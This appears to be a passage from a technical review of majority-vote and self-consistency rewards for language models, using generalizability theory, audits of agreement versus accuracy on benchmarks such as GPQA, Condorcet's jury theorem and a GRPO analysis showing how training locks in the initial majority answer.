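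reliability = [σ²(p) + σ²(pt)] / D

squared validity = σ²(p) / D

Squared validity is also the reliability multiplied by σ²(p)/[σ²(p) + σ²(pt)], which measures how well universe scores in the narrow universe represent those in the broad one. With Smith's components, the reliability is 0.71 and the squared validity is 0.45. Doubling the person × topic component from 0.15 to 0.30 would raise the reliability to 0.77 but lower the squared validity to 0.35. The extra variance repeats perfectly within the narrow universe, so it counts towards reliability, but it doesn't reflect writing ability in general. Unlike Gulliksen's attenuation paradox, this paradox doesn't depend on a curved relation between ability and score.

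Blood pressure readings show how much the choice of universe matters. Brennan reports results from Llabre and colleagues (1988), who took repeated readings from people in a laboratory, at home and at work. For systolic pressure, the dependability of one reading was 0.84 in the laboratory, 0.47 at work and 0.38 at home. The laboratory figure covers only other laboratory readings on the same day. It doesn't measure how well a laboratory reading represents the patient's pressure during the rest of the week.

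The majority-vote reward usually works within a narrow universe of this kind: one model's samples under one wording. In Kane's terms, it rewards reliability within that universe. Widening the universe would expose more kinds of error, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because Kane defines validity as accuracy in estimating the universe score. If every admissible rater overrates long essays, a procedure can estimate the universe score perfectly and still overrate them.

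This is why researchers disagree about whether the theory deals with reliability or validity. Cronbach and colleagues wrote that it "blurs the distinction" between the two. In *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found that most authors present it as a theory of reliability, while others use it to collect evidence of validity. They reanalysed assessments of 214 managers with both generalizability theory and confirmatory factor analysis, which researchers commonly use to study validity, and got comparable results. The choice of statistical method therefore doesn't determine whether a result is evidence of reliability or validity.

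### Agreement between similar and different methods

In 1959, as Jackson and colleagues note, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described reliability and validity as "regions on a continuum". For them, reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity shows in agreement between attempts to measure it by methods that are as different as possible.

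In the restaurant bill example, two samples from one model under the same wording come from similar methods. Using two wordings makes the methods more different, and using two models from different companies makes them more different still. A language model and a calculator program are very different methods, so they are unlikely to agree because both left out the appetizer. Agreement is better evidence of a right answer when the methods would probably not make the same mistake, so some researchers have computed consistency rewards across rewordings or several models.

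The methods have to make different errors, however. Two models from different companies can still agree on a misconception that both learned from the same web pages.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers a large set of questions with numerical answers, and the variance of its answers is 100. In this invented example, the variance has four independent parts:

- 40 comes from differences between the true answers.
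- 30 is systematic error specific to each question, which recurs under every wording.
- 20 is error that depends on how someone words the question.
- 10 is error that changes from one sample to the next.

The questions are the object of measurement, and wording and sampling are the facets. A researcher averages sixteen answers to each question. If all sixteen use one wording, averaging reduces only the sampling variance, from 10 to 10/16, or 0.625, which makes the total variance 90.625. The other 90 stays the same over resampling, so the reliability over resampling is 90/90.625, or 0.993. The squared correlation with the truth is only 40/90.625, or 0.44.

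If the researcher instead spreads the same number of answers over four wordings, with four samples for each, the wording variance also shrinks, from 20 to 5. The total falls to 75.625 and the squared correlation rises to 0.53.

| Answers averaged for each question | Reliability over resampling | Reliability over rewording and resampling | Squared correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 sample | 0.900 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
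| 1 wording, 16 samples | 0.993 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 4 wordings, 4 samples each | 0.992 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited wordings and samples | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

The resampling column gives nearly the same value for sixteen samples of one wording as for four samples of each of four wordings, even though the second design is clearly better. The rewording column shows the difference. But with unlimited wordings and samples, both reliabilities reach 1 while the squared correlation stops at 40/70, or 0.57. The remaining 30 points are systematic error that is part of the universe score. No G-study over wordings and samples could separate this error from the truth, since neither changes between repetitions. To find it, the researcher needs gold labels or a facet across which the errors change, such as other models that make different mistakes.

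Training can make the model's answers to each question identical under the original wording, so that sampling no longer causes inconsistency. This could happen in two ways. The model might learn to give the average of its old answers. The 10 points of sampling variance would then disappear, leaving a total variance of 90, and the squared correlation between a single answer and the truth would be 40/90, or 0.44. Or the model might settle on one of its old answers to each question at random and always repeat it. The 10 points would then become systematic error, the total variance would stay at 100, and the squared correlation would be 40/100, or 0.40.

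Both models would earn the full consistency reward. A single answer from the averaging model is about as accurate as the average of many samples was before training. A single answer from the frozen model is as accurate as one was before training, but averaging sixteen samples no longer raises the squared correlation from 0.40 to 0.44.

A majority vote can go wrong in a similar way, although it doesn't average numbers. If training settles on the policy's most probable answer, it removes the random variation from sampling, as averaging does. But if a less probable answer wins an early vote by chance and the reward then reinforces it, training makes a chance result permanent. The invented numbers also rest on the assumption that training doesn't change the other three parts, but in the restaurant example it changed the systematic error.

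### Language models as raters

Several researchers have run G-studies in which language models score texts. These studies show how large the variance components can be and how much a measure of consistency depends on the facets it leaves out. Because they concern ratings on a scale, they don't directly show how a model's answers to mathematics questions vary.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) is the closest study to Smith's example. It examines a Chinese exam that American students can take for college credit, with the student as the object of measurement. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven AI raters, all older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, scored the 120 texts. With two tasks of each type and two raters,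 the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The table gives the main components for the AI raters' overall scores, then the coefficients for a single rater and a single task.

| AI raters | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Student × task | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Student × task × rater, and noise | 0.311 | 0.396 |
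| Coefficient with the task fixed | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Coefficient with the task random | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The AI raters look more consistent on emails than on stories when the task is fixed, as in the usual correlation between two raters. The order reverses when the aim is to generalize to other tasks. The large student × task component for emails causes both results, as Kane's model predicts. The human raters' coefficients reverse in the same way. They are 0.85 for emails and 0.75 for stories with the task fixed, and 0.54 and 0.57 with the task random. Some of the student × task component may be real, because a student can write one email better than another, but it still makes a single email a poor guide to the student's writing in general. The exact sizes of the components are uncertain because there were only thirty students and two tasks of each type.

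Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave transcripts of 1,946 company earnings calls to seven models from different developers. Each model assigned each call thirteen scores, for measures such as sentiment, clarity and political risk, based on managers' answers to analysts' questions. The call was the object of measurement and the model was the facet. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models giving generally higher scores than others, and 32% from differences between models that varied from call to call.

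These averages show why relative and absolute error need separate coefficients. For a measure with exactly these components, the coefficient for ranking calls would be 0.52 with one model and 0.88 with the average of seven. The coefficient for the level of the scores would be 0.34 with one model and 0.79 with the average of seven. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, the coefficient for the seven-model average reached 0.80 for ranking on ten of the thirteen measures, but for level on only five.

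Agreement also varied greatly between measures. Differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 4% for a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count specific details such as names, dates and amounts of money and divide by the number of words. The models evidently applied this rule differently even though it was clear, and when their counts differ, most of them must be wrong. The high agreement on sentiment is harder to interpret. Sentiment scores averaged over the models correlated at only about 0.3 with an established word-list measure. Boustanifar and Mansouri point out that the word lists are no ground truth either, so the low correlation doesn't show which measure is inaccurate.

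Anand's study has a different object of measurement. Developers use language-model judges to compare AI systems, so Anand took the system as the object, with questions, judges and repeated runs as facets. The main design had 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), nine judges and three runs, on four sets of questions. If s stands for systems, i for questions, j for judges and e for variation between runs, the relative error variance is

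σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of questions, judges and runs. The second term contains no nᵢ. If a judge favours some systems more than other judges do, asking more questions won't remove the preference. With one judge, the coefficient therefore can't rise above σ²(s)/[σ²(s) + σ²(sj)], however many questions the benchmark has. A consistency reward computed under a single wording has the same limit, with wording in place of the judge and extra samples in place of extra questions.

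The ceiling depends on which judges belong to the universe. When Anand used a general scale from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, differences between systems made up only 4.5% of the variance. The ceiling was 0.60 for the full panel, which deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current models. The format of the verdict mattered even more. In a smaller test with eleven systems, the ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two responses instead of marking each one. But this added presentation order as a facet. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and repeating the comparison in the same order would never reveal that.

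Anand's results also quantify Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Two judges were the same model run by different providers, and the change of provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as there was between different current models. In a separate panel of five models with downloadable weights, judges from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, after Anand adjusted for how they used the scale. A panel of closely related judges therefore contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

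Anand tested whether more reliable judges agreed more with human experts, using SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that three experts had rated. Going from a design with one judge and ten articles to one with nine judges and fifty articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems, where 1 is a perfect match, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving over the last four designs. The judges picked out the experts' top three systems in 23% to 32% of cases, against 18.8% by chance, and larger panels did no better. The language models were more consistent with one another than the experts were, so some of the remaining gap may come from disagreement among the experts. The test covers one aspect of quality on an old task, which limits how far the results generalize.

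Expert opinion is itself a substitute when the aim is to improve something else. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared language models' ratings of teaching with how much the students learned. Sixteen models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools on seven aspects of teaching. Trained experts had rated the same lessons. Each teacher also had a value-added measure, an estimate of how much the teacher's students improved beyond what their earlier results and circumstances predicted.

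The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with the experts' ratings. A model's ratings of different aspects also correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' did, which suggests that the models relied on a general impression of good teaching. This impression was often negatively related to the students' gains. Hardy and Kim then tried to improve the ratings by combining models. Requiring a unanimous vote made the ratings match student learning less well, and so did giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge.

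Hardy and Kim's G-study analyses the squared error between the model's rating and the value-added measure, both standardized, for each combination of lesson transcript, rating item, model and prompt. The transcript is in effect the object of measurement, and its universe score is the average error that models make on it. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in this error. Hardy and Kim conclude that the models share much of their misalignment and suggest that similar training data is the cause.

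The decomposition can't establish that cause. Every rating of a lesson is compared with the same value-added estimate, so noise in that estimate shifts the error of all sixteen models together and looks like a shared error. The models may also agree with each other more than with the experts because they saw only transcripts, while the experts watched videos. The unanimous vote is better evidence of a shared bias. Noise in the value-added estimates would weaken the match with learning for single models too, so it doesn't explain why requiring agreement made the match worse.

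## Audits of fixed models: how often is an agreed answer right?

Without any further training, researchers can test whether agreement is a good sign of correctness. They take a fixed model, draw many answers to each question in a set with gold labels, and count how often the agreed answer is right. This gives an estimate of how often a consistency reward would favour wrong answers at the start of training.

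### Fifty samples per question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for an assignment in a graduate computer science course. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and drew 50 samples for each question. The questions came from two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

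For each set of 50 samples, Ding recorded the share that gave the majority answer and whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between share and correctness was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was always higher on AIME than on GPQA. One likely reason is that an AIME question has about a thousand possible wrong answers and a GPQA question only three, so wrong answers coincide less often on AIME.

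GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement among its samples, but that agreement was the least informative about whether an answer was right. On GPQA, an average of 89% of its samples gave the majority answer, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, yet its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). At least four fifths of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in those cases the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time, barely better than the 52% error rate across all cases. These figures imply that it was wrong in about 65% of the cases with lower agreement.

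The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Because of these weaknesses, Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than mini's did (89% against 82%), but this time each model was right on 48% of the questions. The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement is less informative for the larger model.

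Many of the errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question, although only two or three students ran each one on average. Ding also warns that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it isn't.

A model can also agree with itself because it prefers options in a certain position. Ding tested this by giving the two larger models 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions part of the fall could be chance. Mini's majority vote picked the same option in all three orders on 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. In generalizability theory, option order is a facet that repeated sampling holds fixed.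 Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest pattern, after overall skill, in the errors of 24 models, but it depended on a single small model.

### Smaller, newer and reasoning models

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for every GPQA Diamond question from two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lower than its accuracy on the questions where its samples agreed least.

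Voting over the 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on most questions (56.6% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama). For example, if a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer a fifth of the time, a large vote cuts the chance of being right from 20% to almost zero. The averages rose because a few questions gained a lot, up to 66 percentage points for one model and 70 for the other.

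The most recent models in these audits make far fewer errors, at least on professional material. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options, and made three variants for each kind of change. They counted a model as consistent if its answers to the original and the variants scored at least 0.8 for agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

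Their main result is that 60% of the errors were consistent. In more than three quarters of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. However, about 90% of all answers were consistent, so most errors would be consistent even if consistency were a fairly informative sign of correctness. By their counts, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the others. Keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

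The table compares these results with Ding's, including a small extra test of Claude models on 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies define high agreement differently.

| Model | Questions | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among answers with high agreement | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 60% | 50% | Ding |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 48% | 36% | Ding |
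| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | GPQA | 42% | 28% | Ding |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 52% | 48% | Ding |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 37% | 20% | Ding |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA | 42% | 36% | Ding |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 63% | 48% | Bahuguna |
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA | 69% | 71% | Bahuguna |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance | 9% | 6% | Zhang and colleagues |

In every row but one, answers with high agreement are wrong less often than answers in general. But answers with the same level of agreement can have an error rate of 6% or 50%, depending mostly on how hard the questions are for the model.

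Ding's main audit did not cover reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, which can run with or without reasoning on the same parameters. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks).

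Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over the ten comparisons. A majority-vote reward would therefore start with fewer wrong labels on a reasoning model, but where the label was wrong, the wrong samples would agree with each other more often.

Agreement remained a good signal on MATH-500, both with and without reasoning. Althoubi measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smaller Qwen3, agreement reached 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four benchmarks together, it reached 0.81 and 0.87. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by other signs of confidence, such as the probability of the answer's tokens. None of the 280 combinations of method, model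 and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at a moderate temperature. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. Another model judged two answers to mean the same if each implied the other.

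They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, had found a stronger pattern in Meta's early OPT models. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger models tended to be more consistent across rewordings but less accurate.

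Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. The first uses the probability of the answer's tokens. The second prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognize errors from the model's internal activations. The table shows the AUROC of each for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

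| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because it looks for spread between samples and a self-consistent error has none. It therefore cannot score such an error worse than a right answer. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative, because they don't compare samples. Even with access to the model's own activations, it is harder to tell these errors from right answers than it is for other errors.

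Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores. This improved the detection of errors made by Qwen2.5-7B, even when the second model had only 3 billion parameters. The method needs gold labels to train the probes, whereas a consistency reward is meant to replace such labels.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

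In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a jury's majority is more reliable than a single juror. Suppose each juror chooses between two verdicts and is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized jury is right more often than one juror. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. With p = 0.6, a jury of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648.

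Samples from one model meet the independence condition on any single question, because the program draws each one separately from the same distribution. But p can differ from question to question. Two models could each give the right answer in 70% of their samples on a set of yes-or-no questions, yet gain different amounts from voting. If the first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a large vote gets nearly all of them right. If the second is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its votes are right 70% of the time, however many samples they include. GPT-4.1's high agreement on GPQA makes it more like the second model, so it has little to gain from voting.

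With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but still wins the vote because its wrong answers are all different. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, derive a threshold for certainty. Suppose the most common wrong answer has at most 1/L of the total probability of wrong answers. Since that total can't exceed 1, no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so any answer that does must be right. If L is 2, an answer with more than half of the probability is certain to be right. If L is 1, all the errors may fall on one wrong answer, so no level of agreement gives certainty.

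The researchers estimated L for three models that answer questions about charts. A program drew each chart in eight styles from the same data, so they knew the exact answer and that it was the same in every style. Where the majority was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Half of the wrong majorities would need a higher threshold than the median, and estimating L requires gold labels.

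Khanbayov and Kurban also prove that the majority share in a small sample overstates, on average, the probability of the model's most likely answer, because chance partly determines which answer is most common in the sample. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the average majority share over three samples is 75%. The share of sample pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of how often two new samples would agree.

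### Agreement between different models

Condorcet's jurors were different people, so the closest equivalent is a vote among different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

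Tan and colleagues found less overlap than these figures show, but they divided by a different total. In their study, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model gets 70 of them right and repeats the first model's answer on 18 of the other 30. The overlap is 18% by Tan and colleagues' method (18 of 100) and 60% by Kim and colleagues' (18 of 30). Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which leave more room for different mistakes, and required the second model to repeat the error in every sample. A second model can therefore correct many of the first one's errors, even though two models that are both wrong still often agree.

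Almost every model picks certain wrong options, which increases the overlap in errors even between unrelated models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how popular each question's wrong answers were, then calculated how much more often the pair failed together than that popularity predicted. They also measured how alike each pair's writing was, by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed the two models' replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts together instead of separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess in shared failures was 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike.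 Choosing models that write differently might therefore make shared errors rarer, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether it makes a vote more accurate.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested a vote among fifteen models on 305 four-option questions. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of 15 voters with that accuracy and independent errors would be right 98% of the time. The actual vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was better than eleven of the models but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer did not always win the vote.

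Some of the shared errors come from flaws in the questions. Several of the hardest questions refer to a document that the models didn't have, and one contains a contradictory figure. These few questions can't account for most of the gap.

The average correlation between pairs of models' errors, which researchers often use to summarize shared errors, doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose three models each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are uncorrelated between every pair. If all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and each is the only one right on a different quarter, the majority is right 25% of the time. If all three are wrong on a quarter, and each is the only one wrong on a different quarter, the majority is right 75% of the time. Condorcet's theorem requires errors to be independent across the whole group, not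 just between pairs.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 recent models were all wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between the models predicted 2.3%. On GPQA Diamond without the answer options, all the models were wrong on 12.7% of questions. No method that selects one of the models' answers can get these questions right. Training several models on each other's votes would face the same limit at the start, since every candidate label for such a question is wrong.

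### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

When errors are independent, agreement can reveal more than which answer is popular. It can show how accurate each judge is, even if nobody knows the right answers. The idea is easiest to see with three models answering yes-or-no questions. Suppose model i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct, and the models err independently. Two models agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

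aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

If cᵢ stands for 2pᵢ − 1, this rearranges to 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ. The three agreement rates then give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first model is

c₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. It requires one assumption from outside the data, that the models are better than chance, because models that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates.

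In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version for any number of judges and categories, with doctors' assessments of patients as the example. Their method starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each possible answer to each question is correct, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

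Shared errors make the estimates too high. Suppose a common misconception makes three models all wrong on the same 20% of yes-or-no questions, and on the rest each is independently right 90% of the time. Their true accuracy is 72%. Any two agree on all of the questions affected by the misconception and on 82% of the rest, or 85.6% overall. From this, the formula estimates their accuracy at 92%. The error can't be detected from the agreement rates alone, because three independent models with 92% accuracy would have the same pairwise rates.

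Repeated samples from one model break the assumption in the same way. They are independent once the question and the model are fixed, but the method requires them to be independent once the right answer is fixed. If a question is misleading, all of the samples are likely to be wrong. The method would estimate an accuracy of 100% for a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

### The starting odds for a reward

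An audit with gold labels avoids this problem. It measures the share of majority answers that are wrong, which is also the share of wrong labels that a majority-vote reward would use in its first round of training. That share would be 52% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA and about 3% for the reasoning models that Althoubi tested on MATH-500.

The most striking errors in the audits, wrong answers that every sample agrees on, would do little immediate damage under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from those questions. It learns from questions where the samples disagree, and the majority is wrong more often on those. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in about 65% of cases with less than 80% agreement, compared with 48% of cases with higher agreement. Several training methods exclude questions with low agreement, which removes many wrong labels but also many of the questions the model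 could learn from.

An audit of a fixed model cannot show how its answers will change after the first update. Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so two models with the same share of wrong labels could develop differently. If the correct labels strengthen a method that works on many questions, later votes may replace some of the wrong labels with correct ones. But training may also reinforce a misconception if it caused most of the wrong labels, and the majority answer may then become wrong on questions where it had been correct.

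## Mathematics: what the reward does to a single question

A short calculation shows how each update changes the next vote on a question. It treats the policy as a list of probabilities, one for each possible final answer, and leaves out all other questions.

### Two answers and three samples

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability p. GRPO draws three samples and applies the majority-vote reward. If all three agree, nothing changes. If two samples are A and one is B, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of √2/3. The advantages are then +0.71 for each A and −1.41 for the B, so the update makes A more likely. If one sample is A and two are B, the advantages are +0.71 for each B and −1.41 for the A, so the update makes B more likely.

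The update directly changes the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)). Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, one group changes the log-odds by the learning rate times the sum of the A samples' advantages, divided by three.

| Group | Probability | Change in the log-odds of A (× learning rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | p³ | 0 |
| Two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | +√2/3 |
| One A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −√2/3 |
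| Three B | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives the expected change:

(√2/3) · [3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)²] = √2 · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) is large when the samples often disagree and falls to zero as the policy becomes certain. The sign of 2p − 1 sets the direction, so A grows when p is above one half and shrinks when p is below it. At one half the expected change is zero, but this balance is unstable because any group whose samples disagree moves the policy to one side, and the expected updates then move it further in that direction.

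Now suppose A is the right answer. A gold reward would raise A in both of the mixed groups, for an expected change of √2 · p(1 − p). The expected change under the majority-vote reward is therefore 2p − 1 times the change under the gold reward. When the policy is right 90% of the time, the majority-vote change is four fifths as large as the gold change. At 60% it is one fifth as large, and at 40% it is one fifth as large but in the wrong direction.

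In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) derive the expected update for any odd group of three or more samples. Its sign still depends only on whether p is above one half. If training follows the expected update in very small steps, p goes to 1 from any start above one half and to 0 from any start below it. They leave out clipping and the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They also treat all wrong answers as one, which makes the result too pessimistic when the wrong answers are scattered.

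### The initial majority takes over

For questions with more than two possible answers, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an early proposition that the majority-vote reward drives the most probable answer towards a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct. He et al. later worked out the intermediate steps.

They start from a common training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. The number β is the regularization strength, and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference. In their analysis, each round takes the current policy as its reference. The best new policy then has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of every output that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales everything to add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability p, a full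 update takes it to

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose that on one question, one wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the right answer has 35%, and other answers share the remaining 25%. In this example, β is 1 and the reward is held fixed, so it always goes to the wrong answer.

| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
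|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer, though a close second, loses probability in the same proportion as the less common answers, so the ratio between them stays at 35 to 25. The chance that eight samples include at least one right answer falls from 97% before training to 56% after two updates and 28% after three.

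Real training takes one gradient step per round and so moves only part of the way to the full update. He and colleagues prove that the policy still ends up on the initial majority answer if two assumptions hold:

1. The majority is stable, meaning that every vote returns the same answer as the first one.
2. Learning is effective, meaning that each update raises the probability of that answer.

The proof uses a stronger version of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update, because otherwise the probability could keep rising but level off at, say, 90%. Under the stronger assumption, the gap between the probability and 1 eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each round (geometric convergence). If every update were complete, that factor would approach e^(−1/β), or 0.37 in the example. The final policy can still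 write different solutions, in the same relative proportions as before, but they all end in the initial majority answer.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on four problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 samples for each vote. The most common answer to each problem began with only 7% to 15% of the samples. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached about 99% by step 50, and it remained the most common answer throughout. An answer can therefore grow from far below half of the samples to nearly all of them, as long as it leads. However, He and colleagues normally draw eight samples, which makes the vote much noisier than in this check.

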